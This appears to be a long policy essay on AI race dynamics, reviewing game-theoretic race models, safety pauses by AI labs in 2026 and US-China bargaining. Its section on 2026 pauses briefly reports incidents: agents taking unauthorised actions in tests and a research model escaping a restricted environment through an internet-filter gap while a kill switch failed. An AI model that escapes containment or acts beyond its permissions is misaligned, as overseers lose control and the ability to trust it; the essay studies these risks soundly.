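The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts corners whenever the follower is close, even if both are strong, which makes full information the most dangerous case in the first row. In the second row, the teams are less hostile, and full information is safer than partial information because a leader that knows it is well ahead can take more precautions.

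More teams also make a race with full information more dangerous. Going from two teams to five raises the 42% in the first row to 67%, because the average gap between the best two teams halves.

If a government learns that its lead is two months instead of nine, and its rival learns this too, both have a new reason to hurry.

### Luck and the value of winning

In the model so far, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. Two states race for a powerful and dangerous military technology. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a score advantage of 0.2, that chance is 55% when m is 1, 73% when m is 5 and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's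 safety level approaches lead divided by enmity, as in the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes how states' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects risk. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, this knowledge lowered risk when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and raised it above that.

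Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much extra effort would help, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work much better, and it spent far more money to finish quickly.

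Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of bad information. The Soviet Union boasted about its missile production without proving it, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly in response, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

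They trace enmity to two sources, existing hostility and the size of the prize. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if Britain had been the other country building an atomic bomb, and even bitter enemies wouldn't risk a disaster for a slightly better tank. This is a problem for people who want a lead in order to be careful, because the belief that whoever wins AI wins everything makes a lead seem more valuable but also reduces how much safety it allows. If both governments believe this, enmity is close to 1, and in the earlier example a seven-month lead allows seven months of precautions instead of 28.

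Risk rises further if the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance while testing its own version. Precautions still slow each state down, but they now prevent only part of the danger. With enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, both states can choose safety levels 45% lower if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's. This version fits AI better than one in which only the winner is dangerous, because followers also build and test powerful systems.

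### A follower that gambles

A larger lead never increases the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but it sometimes does in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each decides whether to deploy a risky version early or wait until it understands the technology.

If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up, so a lead reduces the shared risk. But a fairly capable follower that is very hostile to the leader will deploy the risky version, because that is its best chance of winning. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up.

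The models differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume the leader can always stay first by taking fewer precautions, whereas Stafford and colleagues let the follower deploy a technology it only half understands while the leader is still learning about it. If AI is closer to the second model, export controls might leave China far enough behind to feel desperate, but close enough that such a gamble could still succeed.

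One way to discourage gambling is to reward the follower for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

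Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an extreme danger may not make both sides careful. In the model, two evenly matched players can each deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it works safely and is worth V to whoever deploys first. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D.

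If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first gets πV − (1 − π)D − I on average, and the other gets −(1 − π)D. Both lose the same amount in a disaster, so the advantage of going first is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. The table uses invented values of V = 3, I = 1 and π = 0.8.

| Cost of a disaster to each player | Result of deploying first | Result of letting the rival deploy | Advantage of going first |
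|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.6 | −4 | 1.4 |
| 40 | −6.6 | −8 | 1.4 |

Both players would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range of conditions where this happens the "suicide region". The region grows with D, the severity of the disaster, because a worse disaster makes deploying less attractive compared with nobody deploying, but doesn't make either player less eager to go first.

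The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than −2.6. Tan defends the assumption for a race already under way. He contrasts this case with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race starts and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which gives one player an explicit head start, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

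Neither player in Tan's model has a lead, either. A leader whose rival needs another seven months doesn't yet face this choice and can use the time to make its system safer. If it raised π from 0.8 to 0.95 before the rival was ready, the value of deploying in the first row would rise from −2.6 to 0.85. Tan's model therefore gives a good reason to want a lead, provided that the leader uses it to improve safety.

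Tan also considers a player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%. With D = 20, the player expects to lose 6 instead of 4 if the rival deploys, so the advantage of going first rises from 1.4 to 3.4. With D = 40, it rises to 5.4. In this case, a worse disaster speeds up the race, and the player would go first even with a system that had no economic value. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. At most one company can be right that its system is the safest, but if each believes this about its own, they all hurry.

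### A safety threshold that rises over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that greater danger makes mutual restraint easier. In the paper's model, a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, and its rival can see this and respond.

In one model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at each moment, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and may be more likely the further the firm is above the threshold. This closely resembles Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range, with one range for everyone.

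A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises, and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. When the danger is the same everywhere above the threshold, the outcome depends on how the hazard, or rate of disaster, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium. The extra growth from racing is worth more to a firm than the safety it gives up.
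- Between that and (1 − g)α, the firms might race or might both keep to the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept going.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3, which was too low to support restraint at g = 0.5, is then enough to rule out constant racing. Faster safety progress helps because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth.

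In the middle range, a leader can't end the race just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would earn more if they slowed down together.

When restraint works, the leader loses its whole lead. It slows down or stops, the follower races until it catches up, and then both advance together at the threshold speed. The leader accepts this because it values a lower risk of disaster more than a lead.

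But a leader that is already too far above the threshold prefers to keep racing forever. It would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up, and its existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. This is a serious objection to building first and settling safety later, because even a leader that sincerely intends to stop could pass the point where stopping is still in its interest.

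### Why hidden models make restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, to represent the months in which companies use new models only internally. Before deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model brings neither profit nor risk. If both firms have slowed down and one secretly returns to full speed, the other keeps going slowly until the first new model is deployed. By then the first firm has a lead that its rival can't remove by racing.

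The table uses their formula with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which both firms will keep to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None: restraint fails even if everything is visible |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

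These values are invented, so only the pattern matters. When the danger is moderate, a short period of secrecy is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an evaluator such as METR work inside the company. For a leader, revealing progress conflicts with the secrecy that protects its lead.

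*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time to leave some chance of avoiding disaster. If they find out too slowly, it can be rational for both to keep going forever, which makes disaster certain.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire for a while, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first.

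### One careful laboratory or a rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between laboratories acting alone and acting together. In the model, three equal laboratories go through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. A disaster at any laboratory wipes out the value of all three, and finishing earlier makes a laboratory more likely to win a commercial prize.

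In the model, laboratories that race finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The rule cuts the share of their computing power spent on capabilities research from 50% to 0.06%. This nearly halts the research at first, but computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end 0.06% is more than a laboratory's entire computing power at the start.

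A laboratory racing two others will delay by a month only if the safety gain is at least 33 times the gain that would persuade all three if they decided jointly. It counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each month of head start improves its odds against a rival by about 8%.

The next table shows what happens when only one laboratory holds back and the others adjust.

| Share of computing power the careful laboratory spends on capabilities | Rivals' share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three follow the same limit |
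|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even nearly stopping achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule does. Most of this effect comes from having one fewer dangerous developer, which would reduce the chance to about 61% if the rivals didn't change their behaviour. The rest comes from the rivals slowing down somewhat.

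These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters chose them by judgement. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capabilities, and adjusted the strength of the competition until they did. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 percentage point reduction in risk depends on all the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 points. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed racing speed.

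Gan's most important assumption is that safety knowledge grows with time. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. If time brought no safety knowledge, delay would only lengthen people's exposure to dangerous systems, and Gan finds that even laboratories acting together wouldn't slow down. Because the model assumes that time improves safety, it can show how much competition would get in the way of a helpful slowdown, but not whether a slowdown would help with oversight.

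Competition can also undo part of an improvement in safety. In Gan's model, when every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the laboratories respond by using 75% for capabilities. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% with the same share for safety under a common rule. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House accord, which calls for audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

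The number of competitors also matters. In Gan's model, going from two laboratories to four shortens the takeoff from 28 months to under 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. It also finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. A country whose lead rests on several competing companies is therefore likely to be less careful than one with the same lead and a single developer.

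### What the models leave out

All these models support some form of coordination. They give much less support for a leader acting alone, and each omits something that would change the value of the lead.

| Model | Leaks and copying | Several firms inside one state | Safety work that rivals can use | Error about one's own safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | Many teams, but no states | No | No |
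| Emery-Xu and colleagues | No | No | No shared research, though the loser's precautions can count | No |
| Tan | No | No | No | Only as a belief that one is safer than the rival |
| Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*) | No, only a delay before rivals see a model | No | One shared threshold, which rises by itself | No |
| Gan | Only if laboratories publish everything | Three laboratories, but no foreign rival | Only if laboratories publish everything | No |

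If we add leaks to the simplest model and set enmity at 0.25, a theft that halves a lead of 0.2 also halves the leader's safety level and raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying espionage in later work, and note that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. None of the models includes a follower that relies on copying the leader and therefore slows down when the leader does, so they may exaggerate how much a careful leader gives up.

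Gan considers complete and immediate publication of capabilities research. No laboratory could then get ahead, so all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. But he leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same publications, so a state that wants to preserve its lead would lose it under this solution.

A domestic rival can limit a leader's safety level more than a foreign one does. Suppose firm A is 0.05 ahead of firm B at home and 0.3 ahead of a foreign competitor. A's enmity is 0.5 with B and 1 with the foreign competitor. The formula then gives A a maximum safety level of 0.3 against the foreign competitor but only 0.1 against B, so B sets the limit. A rule that bound both A and B would let A triple its safety level to 0.3.

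Safety research can make a rival safer without helping it win. If the leader published a way to detect deception that took few resources to use, the follower could adopt it without falling further behind. Most of these models omit this benefit because a developer's precautions protect only its own system. Fudenberg and Koh's shared threshold comes closest to including it, but nobody in the model can speed up the threshold by doing more research. Sharing safety research might help less than expected, however, because Stafford and colleagues find that developers sometimes respond to a safer technology by deploying more dangerous versions of it.

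For oversight, the most important thing these models leave out is that developers can be wrong about the danger. The players know how dangerous their own systems are, or at least know the odds, but developers with weak oversight don't. Suppose the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model both place the safety threshold slightly too high. They slow down together, watch each other closely and keep exactly to the wrong threshold. If the hazard rate just above the true threshold is 0.9 per unit of time, the chance of disaster within one unit is 59%, yet both firms believe it is zero and see no reason to slow down further.

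## Have those in the lead slowed down?

From 2023 to 2025 the best American models were on average about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and for much of that time an American company could have given up some of the lead. OpenAI first paused part of its development over safety in August 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some of their work for weeks at a time, mostly after something had gone wrong.

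### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

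Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to aim for the stricter ones only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

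Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave further reasons. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. The US federal government had little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards were also beyond the reach of any single company. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

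A longer lead would weaken some of these reasons. It would make stopping alone less of a disadvantage and leave more time for slow trials. It wouldn't provide the help from national security agencies that RAND thought the best security would probably need.

Anthropic was close to the front when it made this change, since its best model narrowly led Stanford's comparison the following month. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. OpenAI kept a similar rule and had to apply it less than six months later.

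### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from late July | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Several weeks for most of the training | Its agents took unauthorised actions during tests |
| OpenAI, by mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a new model might be critically dangerous at hacking |
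| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model got round the limits on its internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No particular incident |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each advanced new model to help build its successors | 14 days per model | Worry that self-improvement could accelerate out of control |

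On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that many other research jobs also stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work moved first. The day it announced the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework.

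OpenAI kept its position despite the pause. It had released Astra by 11 September, and the model held the top score on Epoch AI's index until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it in November. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

OpenAI says its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. The lasting delay may exceed the two-week pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the same overhead applied to all of a company's research, the company could do only 83% as much with its chips. Under the square-root rule from earlier, its research would run at 91% of its old speed, a loss of about a month of progress a year. The real loss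 should be smaller, because the overhead applies to only part of the work.

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's example. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September, it disclosed that it had already paused some training after its agents took unauthorised actions in tests. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped, but Anthropic's was secret at the time, so it gave OpenAI no reason to extend its own.

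Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security tasks, and had product teams stop developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its previous work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Most of this work aimed to contain and monitor current models, and it did less for the harder problem of checking systems that people can't understand.

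Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause. She argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Adler thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

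OpenAI's second pause came less than five weeks after it announced the first. On 20 September a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on its internet access, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The resulting pause lasted 11 days, by the dates given in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont describes a wider push in the industry to slow down but doesn't mention any rival that stopped training alongside OpenAI.

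By mid-November OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI was therefore still one of the two leading developers after two pauses totalling less than four weeks and a withheld release. It may still have been delayed without falling behind, since its main rival was dealing with incidents of its own.

### Anthropic slows down without an incident

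Anthropic's November measures are better evidence that a leader will choose to give up time. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

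The lead was small when he announced this on 30 November. Fable 5.2 had set a record three weeks earlier, but OpenAI had since caught up. In early December, it was still too soon to tell whether rivals would follow.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days, although six weeks may seem like a large part of a lead of a few months. The 14-day waiting period postpones them by a few weeks at most. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors, although Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen it over time.

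Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but there is no sign that the delay lowered it.

Anthropic was also moving very fast before it slowed down. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks of a year, it would have made about as much progress in the other 46 as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

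### Has Anthropic given up part of its lead?

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A good example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic revealed in April 2026 but first made available only to selected organisations. The model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software.

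A company that withholds a model may lose customers to a rival, but it can maintain or extend its capability lead by using the model in its own research. To gain time before more dangerous models arrive, it has to slow that research too. Withholding Mythos from the public gave software makers time to repair flaws, but didn't by itself slow the development of its successors.

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a company in front has more influence on its rivals' safety standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

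Karpf (2026) is harsher in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was winning the race in September and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The February change supports his view. The November delay is some evidence against it, but was too small a concession to settle the question.

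### Why insiders say that no company can slow alone

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support a way of slowing AI development. They wrote that no laboratory could slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing its customers and its place at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. In September Altman discussed a possible joint pause with his staff.

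*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this reasoning. It proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask its rivals to join. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they would stop if others did, so the author expects a pause to put them under great pressure to join. Few competitors could catch up much in three months.

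Readers objected that Anthropic could probably make such a gesture only once, and that it might work better later, when more researchers at other companies are worried. One reader thought Anthropic would do more for a global pause by gaining market share and influence. Another said that outsiders had understood why Mythos was dangerous, but that a pause over vague fears, followed by a restart without much progress, would send a weaker signal.

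OpenAI's August pause partly tested the proposal, and the result was discouraging because Anthropic kept insisting that its own safeguards were enough. But OpenAI stopped for only two weeks, largely to deal with its own problems. Nobody has yet tried a long, verifiable pause while publicly asking rivals to match it.

Slowing down can also help a company keep its researchers, a benefit the prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. A company that keeps its best researchers may recover some of the time it loses by slowing down. Freedman expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

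Some of the worry inside the companies is about models the public hasn't seen. In August, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race. A company could keep its riskiest models for internal use, which would protect the public from misuse. But the company could still use them to develop stronger models, and OpenAI itself says that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable.

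### What officials have done with the national lead

The US government could slow all the American companies together, so that none fell behind a domestic rival. But its leaders have mostly treated the lead as something to keep. Trump cited America's lead over China when he turned down Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join one. American models were months ahead when they spoke, so neither regarded a lead of that size as time that could be used to slow down.

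Their position continued an earlier policy. When Trump took office in 2025, he cancelled Biden's order on AI safeguards, saying the order threatened American technological leadership. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it didn't become law. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules.

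After Anthropic revealed Mythos, the US administration began to take part in decisions about new models, and by August a voluntary federal review was in place. The White House accord in September called for audits and internal controls. These steps may help people oversee AI, but none requires a company to slow down, so they don't turn the national lead into extra time for solving oversight problems.

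### Does fear of losing remove safeguards everywhere?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attributes this kind of pattern to a belief it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a state should drop safety rules to win the AI race and impose rules later from a position of strength. Each government then points to its rival as a reason to loosen its own rules, and both end up more exposed to accidents and misuse.

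Abiri argues that the belief rests on three assumptions:

- Extra speed produces a lead that lasts. He replies that AI capabilities spread within months, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Safety rules slow innovation a lot. He replies that well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, and that research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness.
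- A faster state is a safer one. He replies that racing without safeguards makes cyberattacks, propaganda and biological weapons easier, and in the long run leads states to deploy systems they can't control.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because such percentages measure a lead poorly and the gap on one major index widened again in late 2026. The second applies well to testing and reporting rules, but less well to waiting periods and limits on computing power, which are meant to slow companies. The third is the most relevant to oversight because it doesn't depend on whether the lead lasts, since a state that wins by deploying a system it can't control gains little security either way.

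Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips, but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules for generative AI, but kept its security assessments and its requirement that companies register their algorithms. Abiri admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is more circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private.

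Governments have also added safeguards during the race. California, New York and the European Union have all begun to require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Fear of losing seems to block only the rules that would slow developers the most.

People who want a longer lead can reply that Abiri describes a close race. If China were three years behind, an official could no longer say that a six-month delay would let China win. A company could miss a release without giving a foreign rival the chance to overtake it, and voters might be less willing to accept the danger. On this view, the brief pauses of 2026 show how leaders behave when their lead is small.

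The record can't refute this, because no developer has had a lead of years while its models were dangerous enough to make slowing down worthwhile. China was 14 months behind at one point between 2023 and 2025, and OpenAI didn't pause, but Amodei argues that researchers could have learned little by slowing down with the models of 2023. A longer lead might also be less useful than its supporters hope. Even if China fell years behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would still be weeks apart and would still answer to investors. It would therefore be largely up to the government to use the extra time, and the president already cites America's lead as a reason to keep going.

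## Would rivals accept a leader's terms?

American officials have mostly kept the national lead instead of using it to slow down. Aschenbrenner expects the lead to be useful later, when the United States is so far ahead that China accepts American safety rules in return for a share of the benefits. China would still have its own AI, so the plan needs its consent. A rival that expects to lose has something to gain from a deal, but it may instead act before it becomes too weak to do so.

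### What a deal is worth to each side

A race is dangerous for both sides, so in principle both can do better by agreeing to stop it. In an invented example, control over what AI produces is worth 100 points. If the race continues, there is a 25% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Otherwise, the leader wins 80% of the time. Racing is worth 60 points on average to the leader and 15 to the rival. An agreement that prevented the catastrophe would leave all 100 points to share, and both sides would prefer it to racing if the rival got between 15 and 40.

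A longer lead lets the leader demand better terms. If the leader's chance of winning rose to 90%, the rival would accept anything above 7.5 points. This is the logic behind Anthropic's view that talks with China work best when the American lead is large.

The leader could offer a rival chips, access to its best models, or knowledge about how to make AI safe. Chips and model access would shrink the leader's lead, but it could deliver them gradually and stop if the rival cheats.

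A leader gives up much less by sharing safety knowledge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share a solution to alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. For the same reason, safety knowledge is a weak bargaining chip. Keeping a safety method secret would increase the danger to the leader itself, so a rival would have good reason to doubt a threat to do so.

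### A promise that the leader could break later

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why two sides may fight even though a peaceful deal would suit both. One reason is that a side whose power is growing can't commit to keeping today's bargain once it is stronger.

Suppose the leader in the example promises the rival 25 points if it stops racing. A year later the leader is much further ahead and would win a renewed race 96% of the time. Racing would then be worth only 3 points to the rival, so the leader could cut the rival's share from 25 points to just over 3, and the rival would have no better option. A rival that foresees this will value the promise at about 3 points, while racing today is worth 15, so it will turn down an offer that both sides would prefer to a race.

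The faster the balance of power shifts, the more serious this problem is. If the American lead stayed at seven months, the United States would have little more power to break its promise next year than it has now. If self-improving AI widened the gap quickly, the promise would be much less credible. Aschenbrenner thinks the lead matters most during this period of rapid improvement.

The leader could make its promise more credible by handing over chips before the rival has to do anything, or by leaving the rival strong enough to punish a breach. Either would reduce the advantage that gives the leader its bargaining power. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but that would come too late for a deal they have to make before such AI exists.

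Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that the United States can reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and can then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that Americans will still care about a safety regime once they have won. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States. China would have to trust both the president who signed the deal and whoever governed the United States after its victory.

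### What a rival might do before the gap widens

A rival that rejects the deal can race harder, steal the leader's models or sabotage its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect strong incentives for sabotage, and perhaps for missile strikes on data centres, if a state believes its rival is about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. If sabotage made the two sides in the example equal, the rival would expect 37.5 points. Sabotage would then be better for the rival than accepting 25 points, even from a leader certain to keep its word, if it lost less than 12.5 points to retaliation.

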